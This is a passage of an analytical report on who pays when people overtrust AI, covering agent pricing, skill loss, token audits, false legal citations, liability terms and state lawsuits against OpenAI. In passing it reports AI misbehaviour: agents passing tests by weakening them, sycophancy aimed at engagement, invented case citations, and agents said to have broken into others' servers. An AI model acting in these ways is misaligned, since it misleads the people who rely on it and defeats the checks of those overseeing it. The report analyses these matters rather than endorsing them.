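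These companies were trying to stop losing money on their heaviest users, and there is no sign that they chose metering to encourage careless use. But metering changed what heavy use is worth to them. GitHub expected it to reduce "the need to gate heavy users" and promised to loosen its usage limits afterwards. It also withdrew a fallback that had let people who ran out of requests continue with a cheaper model. Users who run out of credits now have to buy more or stop, unless their employer's budget allows for more.

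Claude Code combines both kinds of pricing. Subscribers have an allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and they can buy credits to continue past either. Anthropic pays for wasted use until an allowance runs out, after which the customer does. According to Anthropic's guide to the product's costs, someone on an individual plan who reaches their own spending limit gets a prompt to raise or remove it without leaving the program. This is convenient, but it means customers decide whether to spend more when stopping is most annoying.

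The cache also expires sooner once customers start paying for tokens. It lasts an hour within the subscription but five minutes on credits, unless the customer changes a setting. After a ten-minute break from a session with 100,000 tokens of history, rereading that history costs about 80 cents at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with about 2 cents if it were still cached. Storing text for longer costs more, so the shorter default may be cheaper for people who work without breaks, even though it looks self-serving.

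### Letting the agent work alone

Metered sellers earn more when developers let agents run for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that they do so as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without asking permission in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from an instruction until Claude stops.)

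Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since the most common reason people interrupted was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved.

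Anthropic measured how often people interrupted Claude Code but not how often they should have. With an interruption rate of 9%, users could be supervising carefully or missing most of the mistakes. Experienced users may also give Claude longer tasks, so they could interrupt more often per turn but less often per hour of work. Claude Code asked for permission by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may be due to people discovering the setting.

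Better evidence of overreliance comes from people who do approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users agree to 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, and users do reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have had less reason to care, but the decline suggests that repetition itself reduces attention.

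Anthropic used these results to justify letting an automatic check, instead of the user, review each command. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Longer unattended runs would bring in more money from customers who pay by the token, so the company has a financial interest in the conclusion. However, it first made the new mode the default on its subscription plans, where longer runs mostly cost it money, and initially left it optional for customers who pay by the token.

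### AI help and coding skill

A developer can supervise an agent only if they understand the code it has written. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, work done through Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI impairs that understanding. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that kept counting while other functions ran. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could supply the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

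The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience.

Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Participants chose their own approach and the groups were tiny, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who chose each one.

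Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the tasks, and the assistant they tested was not an agent. They expect agents to impair learning more because agents require even less thought from the user, but they did not test this. AI does not always impair learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates given AI while studying a new topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test than those without it, and the advantage lasted at least a week.

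If developers do lose skill, they might become less likely to stop using agents. Suppose a developer could once fix a certain kind of bug in an hour, but needs two hours after a year of handing such bugs to an agent. If their time is worth $60 an hour, the most it is worth paying for the fix has risen from $60 to $120. Giving up agents altogether is now harder, but the developer can still switch from Claude Code to Codex. This kind of skill loss therefore benefits every seller about equally, so each has little reason to cause it. However, a developer who can no longer judge code may not be able to tell that a rival's agent is better, and so may stay with their current one.

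Nobody has shown that this happens. Shen and Tamkin did not measure whether people bought or renewed anything. Participants in the puzzle experiment who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but they had chosen to ask, so the help may not have caused this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found that those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to elite competition teams. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the gap in the evidence is structural, because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. A seller could fill the gap by giving volunteers a yearly coding test without AI and comparing their scores with their spending and renewals.

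### Tokens the buyer can't check

Customers who pay by the token rely on the seller to count the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the same text can often be divided into tokens in several ways. A dishonest seller could therefore split "overcharging" into three tokens instead of two and charge 50% more for it, while the customer would see the same word.

Hidden reasoning is even harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sellers often show only a summary of it. According to Anthropic's guide, the company bills this reasoning as output, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens per request. At $40 per million tokens, 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost 80 cents. If a seller reported 24,000 instead of 20,000, the customer would pay another 16 cents and, without the full text, could not check the count.

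A seller could also count usage honestly but make the model give needlessly long answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways of doing this and found that all of them lengthened answers substantially without making them much less useful. The paper also describes a check that customers can run, which is to add an instruction that would normally make answers longer. If the service already pads its output, its answers will grow much less than an honest service's would.

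Other audits look for false token counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe one in which a trusted outsider keeps sending requests until the reported numbers become too improbable for an honest seller. They prove that it will eventually catch any seller who misreports, with little risk of accusing an honest one. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three kinds of audit and concluded that they can discourage overcharging but can't guarantee that a bill is right, because the seller controls the evidence. A guarantee would require verifying the computation itself, for example by having a third party run the request again.

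These papers show that overcharging is possible and profitable, but they do not report that any company has done it. A company caught overcharging would risk losing its business customers.

In tests of eight models by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the models differed in the same way even on problems that all eight solved. Most also used more tokens on problems that none of them solved, apparently because they couldn't tell when to give up. This inefficiency makes money for a company that charges by use, but it also makes the agent slower and costs the company money on its flat-rate plans. Companies probably didn't design the inefficiency, but charging by use gives them less reason to fix it.

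### Budgets, tests and rivals

Business customers have good reason to watch their spending. Claude Code costs an average of around $13 per developer per active day, according to Anthropic's current guide, up from $6 a day in an earlier version, *Manage costs effectively*. VentureBeat reports that a dashboard showing use and spending was among the features large customers requested most. Anthropic lets administrators cap spending and tells developers how to use fewer tokens, such as by clearing the history between unrelated tasks. Its *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* recommends doing most of a job with a smaller model and using an expensive one only at key moments. This advice costs Anthropic some revenue in the short run, but customers may leave if a bill shocks them.

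A company can track its spending on coding agents without knowing how much work it got in return. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared token use with commits, the saved changes that make up a program, for 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains over five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th.

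Much of that may still be useful. In a survey at the same company, nearly nine in ten evaluations of coding agents by technical staff mentioned using them for work other than coding, such as research and planning. Commits also don't measure quality. But a manager who saw only the token count could not have told whether a week was productive.

Some managers have rewarded token spending itself. Agarwal and colleagues cite reports that Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for it, and that staff at Meta competed on an internal dashboard to be the top user. Other managers have become sceptical. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said that the link between tokens and finished features "is not there yet".

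Developers can also check software by running it, a safeguard that medical or personal advice lacks. If an agent breaks the checkout page, a test may reveal the problem within minutes, and the developer will think less of the agent. But tests catch only the failures someone thought to test for, and the agent may have written the tests itself. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and the people whose data leaks when someone finds it may never have heard of the agent or the developer who trusted it.

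Competition holds prices down somewhat. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, and GPT-5's low token use gave OpenAI an advantage that customers could measure. But a 20% discount saves nothing if the model uses 25% more tokens, so buyers need to compare the cost of finished tasks. Few can do this easily, because the same task can cost twice as much on a second run.

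### Paying for results

Outcome-based pricing should remove the seller's incentive to waste tokens, because the seller pays for them. It is most familiar in customer service. Intercom, which makes software for support teams, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer said the answer had helped, or left without asking for anything more.

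A customer who leaves may be satisfied, may have given up, or may have believed a wrong answer. Suppose that, of 100 conversations, 40 end with a correct answer, 8 with a wrong answer that the customer believes, and 12 with the customer giving up. The other 40 go to a human. The seller counts 60 resolutions and charges $0.99 for each, or $59.40 in total, so the business pays about $1.49 for each problem the agent solved. If the seller made it harder to reach a human and ten more people gave up, it would earn another $9.90.

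Unlike metered pricing, which rewards long conversations, this kind of contract rewards ending them. It also pays the seller directly for overreliance, because a customer who believes the agent when it gives the wrong refund deadline brings in 99 cents, while one who questions it may bring in nothing. The customer neither chose the agent nor pays for it. The business that chose it will hear from some of the customers the agent misled, but not from those who never find out.

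When the seller's software counts a customer's silence as success, the seller is in effect judging its own work. The business could instead have its staff check a random sample of conversations and pay only for the share they judged correct. It could also withhold payment if a customer came back with the same problem within two weeks. This would catch many customers who gave up but few who believed a wrong answer.

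Coding agents would raise the same difficulty. A contract might pay for each change that passes the tests, but an agent can sometimes pass by weakening the tests. If the contract instead paid for each change that a developer accepted into the program, the seller would earn as much from a developer who accepted the code without reading it as from one who had checked every line.

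## False citations in court filings

A lawyer who signs a brief that an AI model wrote is in much the same position as a developer who accepts code without reading it, except that an opposing lawyer and a judge may check the brief. American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. If a model doesn't produce a suitable real decision, it may invent one with a plausible name and page number. When someone notices, the court often works out what the mistake cost and who has to pay, so these cases show more clearly than most who bears the losses from misplaced trust.

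### The Flycatcher case

In December 2024 the toy company Flycatcher sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement and unfair competition. Steven Feldman represented one of the sellers, Affable Avenue. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) describes how he prepared the company's defence but doesn't record what he typed into any AI program.

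Feldman had given up his subscription to Casetext, a legal database, because of the cost. He told the court that he found cases through Google and vLex, a cheaper research service with some AI features. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, including one by a citation checker called Paxton AI. He could have looked up the cases on public accounts at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 did not exist, and Feldman admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors, but Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases.

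Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors two days after the filing. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected brief, but MacMull refused and told the court. Feldman's written explanation invoked the scribes of ancient Assyria and included a false quotation from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made fake AI citations notorious. In August 2025, while waiting for his hearing, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case.

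In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. The court will set damages later. In October, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York federal judge had ordered a lawyer, evidently Feldman, to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

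Feldman relied on AI to check AI, which looks like overtrust. But Failla found that he either knew his methods would probably produce false citations or avoided finding out. He would have learned little from a clearer warning in the software. He was more like the user in the earlier example who skips a check because others bear most of the loss, although he may have underestimated his own share.

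### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely used list of such cases. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

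The number of cases worldwide seems to have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes this mostly to better AI models and tools. Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but Robert gives only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

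With a few exceptions, Charlotin lists a case only if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It includes warnings as well as punishments. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to search.

These limits make it hard to estimate how often false citations occur. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier count of 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million filings since 2023 and gets about one in 41,000. This is a minimum, as Clio acknowledges, and most of those filings may not have involved AI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Charlotin,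 who has developed a citation checker and might gain from alarm about false citations, thinks the problem is not major.

*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder to spot than an invented case because a quick search will find the cited case.

### Who bears the costs

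The most expensive American example on Charlotin's list is *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) uses the court's orders to trace the costs. Three briefs for the plaintiffs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations, for which the court imposed fines. Judge Mark Clarke dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and ordered their two lawyers to pay $110,204.38. The table combines that case with others.

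| Who bears the cost | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers on the case | *Couvrette* | $95,998.72 for the lead lawyer and $14,205.66 for the local one |
| Client | *Flycatcher* | The case, with damages still to come |
| Opposing party | *Couvrette* | $94,704.38 in legal fees, which the two lawyers must repay |
| Court | A Pennsylvania business dispute | Time spent checking the brief, without a price |
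| Developer | *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | $10.3 million claimed, with the case still pending in October |

The first and third rows overlap because most of what the lawyers owe is compensation for their opponents' fees, and only $15,500 is a fine. Most penalties are far smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000.

The lawyers' own decisions caused their losses, so those losses are not externalities. Some lawyers accept the risk, as Failla found Feldman had, while others fail to foresee it. According to the ABA Journal, Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer in *Couvrette*, told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs. Clarke penalised him for exercising no oversight.

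A client's loss is an externality if the client had no part in the decision to use AI. The law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice. The plaintiff in *Couvrette* may have caused much of her own loss, since Clarke cited unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. The lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, has since told the court that he never used AI.

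The opposing party's costs are a clear externality, at least until someone repays them. Fee awards are meant to make the careless side pay, but they can go unpaid. By June 2026, six months after Clarke imposed a $15,500 fine on Brigandi, he had not paid even that. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyers who checked the citations did not represent the opposing party.

Courts seldom recover the cost of the time they spend on false citations. In the Pennsylvania dispute, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania itself found eight inaccurate or unsuitable citations in one motion. Taxpayers pay for this work, which also delays other people's hearings. False citations can also affect the judgment. Charlotin lists *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case in which both a lawyer and a judge relied on AI material and an appeals court reversed the result.

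Oregon's state appeals court charges $500 for each false citation. Clarke adopted that rate but added the opponents' fees, reasoning that a lawyer might otherwise decide that skipping the research was worth the fine. If courts catch one false citation in five, for example, a lawyer pays an average of $100 for each one, which is 24 minutes of work at $250 an hour. A lawyer who faced only the fine would then save money by skipping any research that took longer than that.

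### How contracts place the loss

None of these orders required an AI company to pay anything, and the companies' contracts would make it hard for the lawyers to recover much from them. The table shows four companies' American consumer terms as of late 2025 and how each company has promoted its products.

| Company | Warning in its terms | Most it would owe a user | How it has promoted its AI |
|---|---|---|---|
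| OpenAI | Output isn't a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice | $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater | Altman compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert |
| Anthropic | Users should confirm output before relying on it | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | A version of Claude for financial analysis |
| Google | Users shouldn't rely on it for legal, medical or financial advice | $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater | Gemini as a personal research assistant |
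| Microsoft | Copilot is for entertainment, and users shouldn't rely on it for important advice | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | Copilot as an "everyday AI companion" |

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI, about 0.2% of what the lawyers in *Couvrette* owe. Consumer law may override such caps in some places, and large businesses can negotiate their own terms. Microsoft's entertainment warning also applied only to the consumer version of Copilot, although many people use that version for work.

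The warnings and the advertising don't strictly contradict each other, since human experts also make mistakes. But a person who believed the advertising would ask legal questions even though the terms warn against relying on the answers, and the company would collect the subscription fee without bearing the risk. All four companies do accept one large risk for business customers. Under certain conditions, they promise to defend these customers against copyright claims over the AI's output. Sellers can evidently take on liability when enough customers refuse to buy without that protection.

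A liability cap binds only people who agreed to it, so it doesn't protect the company against anyone else. The insurer Nippon Life is testing this in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Nippon Life (2026) alleges that ChatGPT gave legal assistance to Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim and wanted to reopen it. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, she uploaded her lawyer's letters, ChatGPT validated her distrust of him, and she then filed dozens of motions that courts found served no legitimate purpose. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI replied that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI*.

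If the allegations are true, the insurer incurred legal bills because of a conversation it took no part in. Nippon may still find it difficult to win. Kalish points out that it sued under an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a different law, which bans corporations from providing legal services, seems to fit better.

### Warnings before a court and a tribunal

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how a warning to users can protect a company against someone who never agreed to its terms. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl it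 couldn't open the document. The court also found no negligence, and Walters had suffered no actual damage because Riehl soon realised the claim was false and never published it.

The ruling offers only limited support for warnings, because Riehl knew enough to doubt the answer. Someone who overtrusts ChatGPT might have repeated it, and a person in Walters's position would then be harmed by an answer whose disclaimer they never saw. The ruling also gives companies a legal reason to display general warnings, even if users ignore them.

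A business that provides a chatbot to its own customers has less protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt bought tickets after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim the bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

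The two decisions are reasonably consistent. Riehl had good reason to doubt a general assistant's summary of a document it couldn't open, but an airline's customer is entitled to assume that the airline knows its own fares. Air Canada could also have corrected the answer for every later customer, whereas Moffatt could only have avoided his own loss.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance could spread these losses, but some insurers have been trying to avoid covering them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for many American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which often cover businesses against claims such as defamation. With such an exclusion, a business that used a chatbot and faced a claim like Walters's might have to pay for its own defence. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for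 policies that cover professional errors and the decisions of company directors. Insurers don't have to use either wording, and a few have sold cover specifically for chatbot mistakes.

Malpractice insurance typically pays clients who lose money through a lawyer's negligence, but it often doesn't cover fines. Excluding AI-related errors from coverage would hurt clients as well as lawyers. If Affable won a malpractice suit against an uninsured lawyer who couldn't pay, it would be left with the loss. If insurers instead charged less to firms with a proper checking procedure, firms would have a reason to adopt one before anything went wrong.

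### Who can prevent the errors most cheaply

Courts have good reason to put the loss on the lawyer. A lawyer has to read the cases in a brief anyway, so checking that they exist adds almost no work. The lawyer also knows which document is going to a judge, while the developer sees only one request among billions. If developers paid for every false citation, lawyers would have less reason to check, and prices would rise for careful users too. Clio compares AI with a typist or a junior associate, whose mistakes are already the signing lawyer's responsibility, and doubts that any new rule is needed.

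The argument draws on *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This often means placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. For a single brief, that is clearly the lawyer, since looking up Feldman's 60 citations at two minutes each would have taken two hours.

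The answer can change when the same error occurs in thousands of briefs. Suppose, with invented figures, that people use an assistant to write 100,000 briefs a year and that 10% contain a false citation. Each of these bad briefs that reaches a court costs everyone involved $5,000. A user can check a brief for $100, or the developer can spend $2 million a year on a system that looks up every citation and catches 80% of the bad briefs.

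| | Every user checks | Half of users check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without the developer's system | $10 million | $30 million |
| Cost with it | $12 million | $12 million |

If every user checks, the system wastes $2 million. If only half check, the system cuts the number of bad briefs that get through from 5,000 to 1,000 and saves $18 million. The developer can then prevent most of the errors cheaply, but it has little financial reason to build the system unless it bears some of the losses from bad briefs. In a later article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked who was best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. Here, the developer can see how many of its citations are false, while each user sees only a few.

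Many people apparently don't check the citations AI gives them. The number of cases involving American lawyers kept rising after courts began to impose fines in 2023. This is weak evidence that fines don't work, because the use of AI also grew and there might have been more cases without the fines. But if Charlotin is right about the recent decline, better products reduced the number of cases after three years of publicised punishments had not.

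Developers can't eliminate the problem, though. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools, which look up documents before answering, still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A program can easily confirm that a case exists, but confirming that the case supports the argument is much harder, and lawyers are trained and paid to make that judgment.

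The argument that professionals should pay is weakest for non-professionals, who account for 59% of the American cases on Charlotin's list. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools, and calls it a scandal that the tools have betrayed so many of them. These people can search for a case name online, but they may not know that models invent cases or be able to tell whether a real case is relevant. They are also the most likely to trust an assistant because it sounds confident.

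Calabresi's test therefore supports dividing the loss. Lawyers should answer for what they sign, including invented cases, because they have a duty to read the cases they cite, and doing so would expose the invented ones. Developers are better placed to prevent invented citations in answers to the general public, and should probably bear some of the loss when they don't. Developers would have no reason to prevent errors in bulk if the last person to handle the document were always liable, while always holding the developer liable would have let Feldman off.

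### What errors cost developers

Product failures can hurt developers even without a lawsuit. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after an advertisement for its chatbot, then called Bard, contained a factual error about a telescope. Investors were also worried about competition from Microsoft, so the error alone may not explain the fall. Still, developers have a strong reason to fear public mistakes that are clearly their own.

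False citations often become public, usually without the name of the tool's developer. Vaquill found that about 79% of the American cases involving lawyers list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but that may only reflect how many people use it. Lawyers choosing a research tool can't learn much from this about which one invents fewer cases.

Refunds and cancellations are small compared with the harm false citations cause. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber who left after a case like *Couvrette* would cost OpenAI only $20 a month. Companies that sell research tools to law firms have more to lose, because one embarrassed firm may cancel many expensive subscriptions and tell other firms why.

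Courts could strengthen this pressure by finding out which AI tool produced each false citation. In June 2026 a federal appeals court told lawyers who discover such an error to report it and "disclose its source". If judges routinely published the name of the tool and whether it was a free chatbot or a specialist product, buyers would have a reason to avoid tools that appeared more often than their number of users would explain.

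## Lawsuits and laws against design for engagement

None of the fines for false citations was imposed on the company whose model invented the cases. Families and state governments are trying to make developers pay for other kinds of harm, and legislatures have begun to regulate how chatbots hold people's attention. Most of these efforts protect children or users of companion apps. They offer much less protection to an adult who believes ChatGPT's wrong answer about a tax deadline, although some of the states' claims would cover that person too.

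### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful, and also that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

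The complaints cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. Most of the harms they describe are or could become physical, such as encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and support for delusions. But they also mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking, which are closer to ordinary overreliance.

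The suits rest mainly on state consumer protection laws. Nebraska, for example, is suing under two such laws and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Montana adds privacy claims, and Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and limits on the testing of advanced models.

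OpenAI answered that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, along with parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI's answer addresses the claims about children more than those about reliability. The suits have only just begun, so their claims are unproven.

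### Florida's complaint

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts and also names Sam Altman as a defendant. Its allegations resemble those of the eight states, and it details how flattery is supposed to make money.

According to Florida, OpenAI profits from "ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it" because agreement draws people into longer conversations, which give the company more training data and lead some users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The state calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people. Employees' accounts of the April 2025 update support the claim that OpenAI pursued return visits, but not that it intended ChatGPT to flatter users. If the case goes forward, OpenAI may have to hand over internal messages that show whether it did.

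Florida's complaint describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, price tamales and fix cars, and alleges that they never mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also quotes Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida contrasts the advertisements with fabricated court cases, tax advice to a user that included the line "You do NOT need a CPA", and a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. The 45% figure covers several assistants and only their answers about news, so it is not ChatGPT's general error rate.

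Florida's evidence on dependency and critical thinking is weaker. The state cites the four-week trial in which heavy users of ChatGPT were lonelier, but that trial could not show that ChatGPT caused their loneliness. It also cites an experiment in which 83% of people who wrote with AI could not remember a passage they had just produced, and a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. Someone may forget an essay that ChatGPT wrote and still be able to write the next one without help. Neither these findings nor the studies of coding skill have established a lasting decline in ability.

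Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Other counts allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The fraud count covers only the claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

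Of the counts in the complaint, deception fits overtrust best. If a seller's advertising had created the mistaken belief in the earlier example, a state could penalise the seller under deception law. OpenAI can reply that it tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth, and perhaps that comparing a product to a team of experts is ordinary sales talk. Deception law is also of little use if the belief came from the fluency of the answers rather than from the company's promises, though Florida argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language are themselves misrepresentations.

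Florida is seeking damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and an order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted ten misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $100,000, about what OpenAI earns in a minute. If it counted one violation for each of two million users, the maximum would be $20 billion.

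In August, Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI was fighting to keep the case away from a state jury. On 28 September the attorney general asked for a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the request cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' servers. The emergency request therefore has little to do with flattery, and the order would leave adults' conversations with ChatGPT mostly unchanged.

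### Texas and the question of proof

Texas then sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October, under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's online safety. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the allegation that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", which is nearly identical to wording in Florida's complaint. Texas also alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust and increase their engagement.

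In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on use by minors, and a court-appointed expert who would have to approve new models. OpenAI said it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and repeated its call for industry-wide rules (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

Ken Paxton, the attorney general, was then in a close race for the US Senate. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company sells the rival assistant Grok, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. The allegations may still be true, but the race and Musk's funding are reasons to judge them by the evidence rather than trust them because a state is making them.

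Texas may have less to prove than a private plaintiff would. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) says that the state reads its law as allowing it to pursue a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm. On that reading, Texas could win by showing that OpenAI's public statements differed from its conduct, without proving that anyone had believed ChatGPT or been injured by it.

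Deception law is useful for deterring exaggerated claims but poor at repaying people for their losses. Civil penalties go to the state, so a user who paid a tax fine because of a wrong answer might receive nothing.

### Injured users and their families

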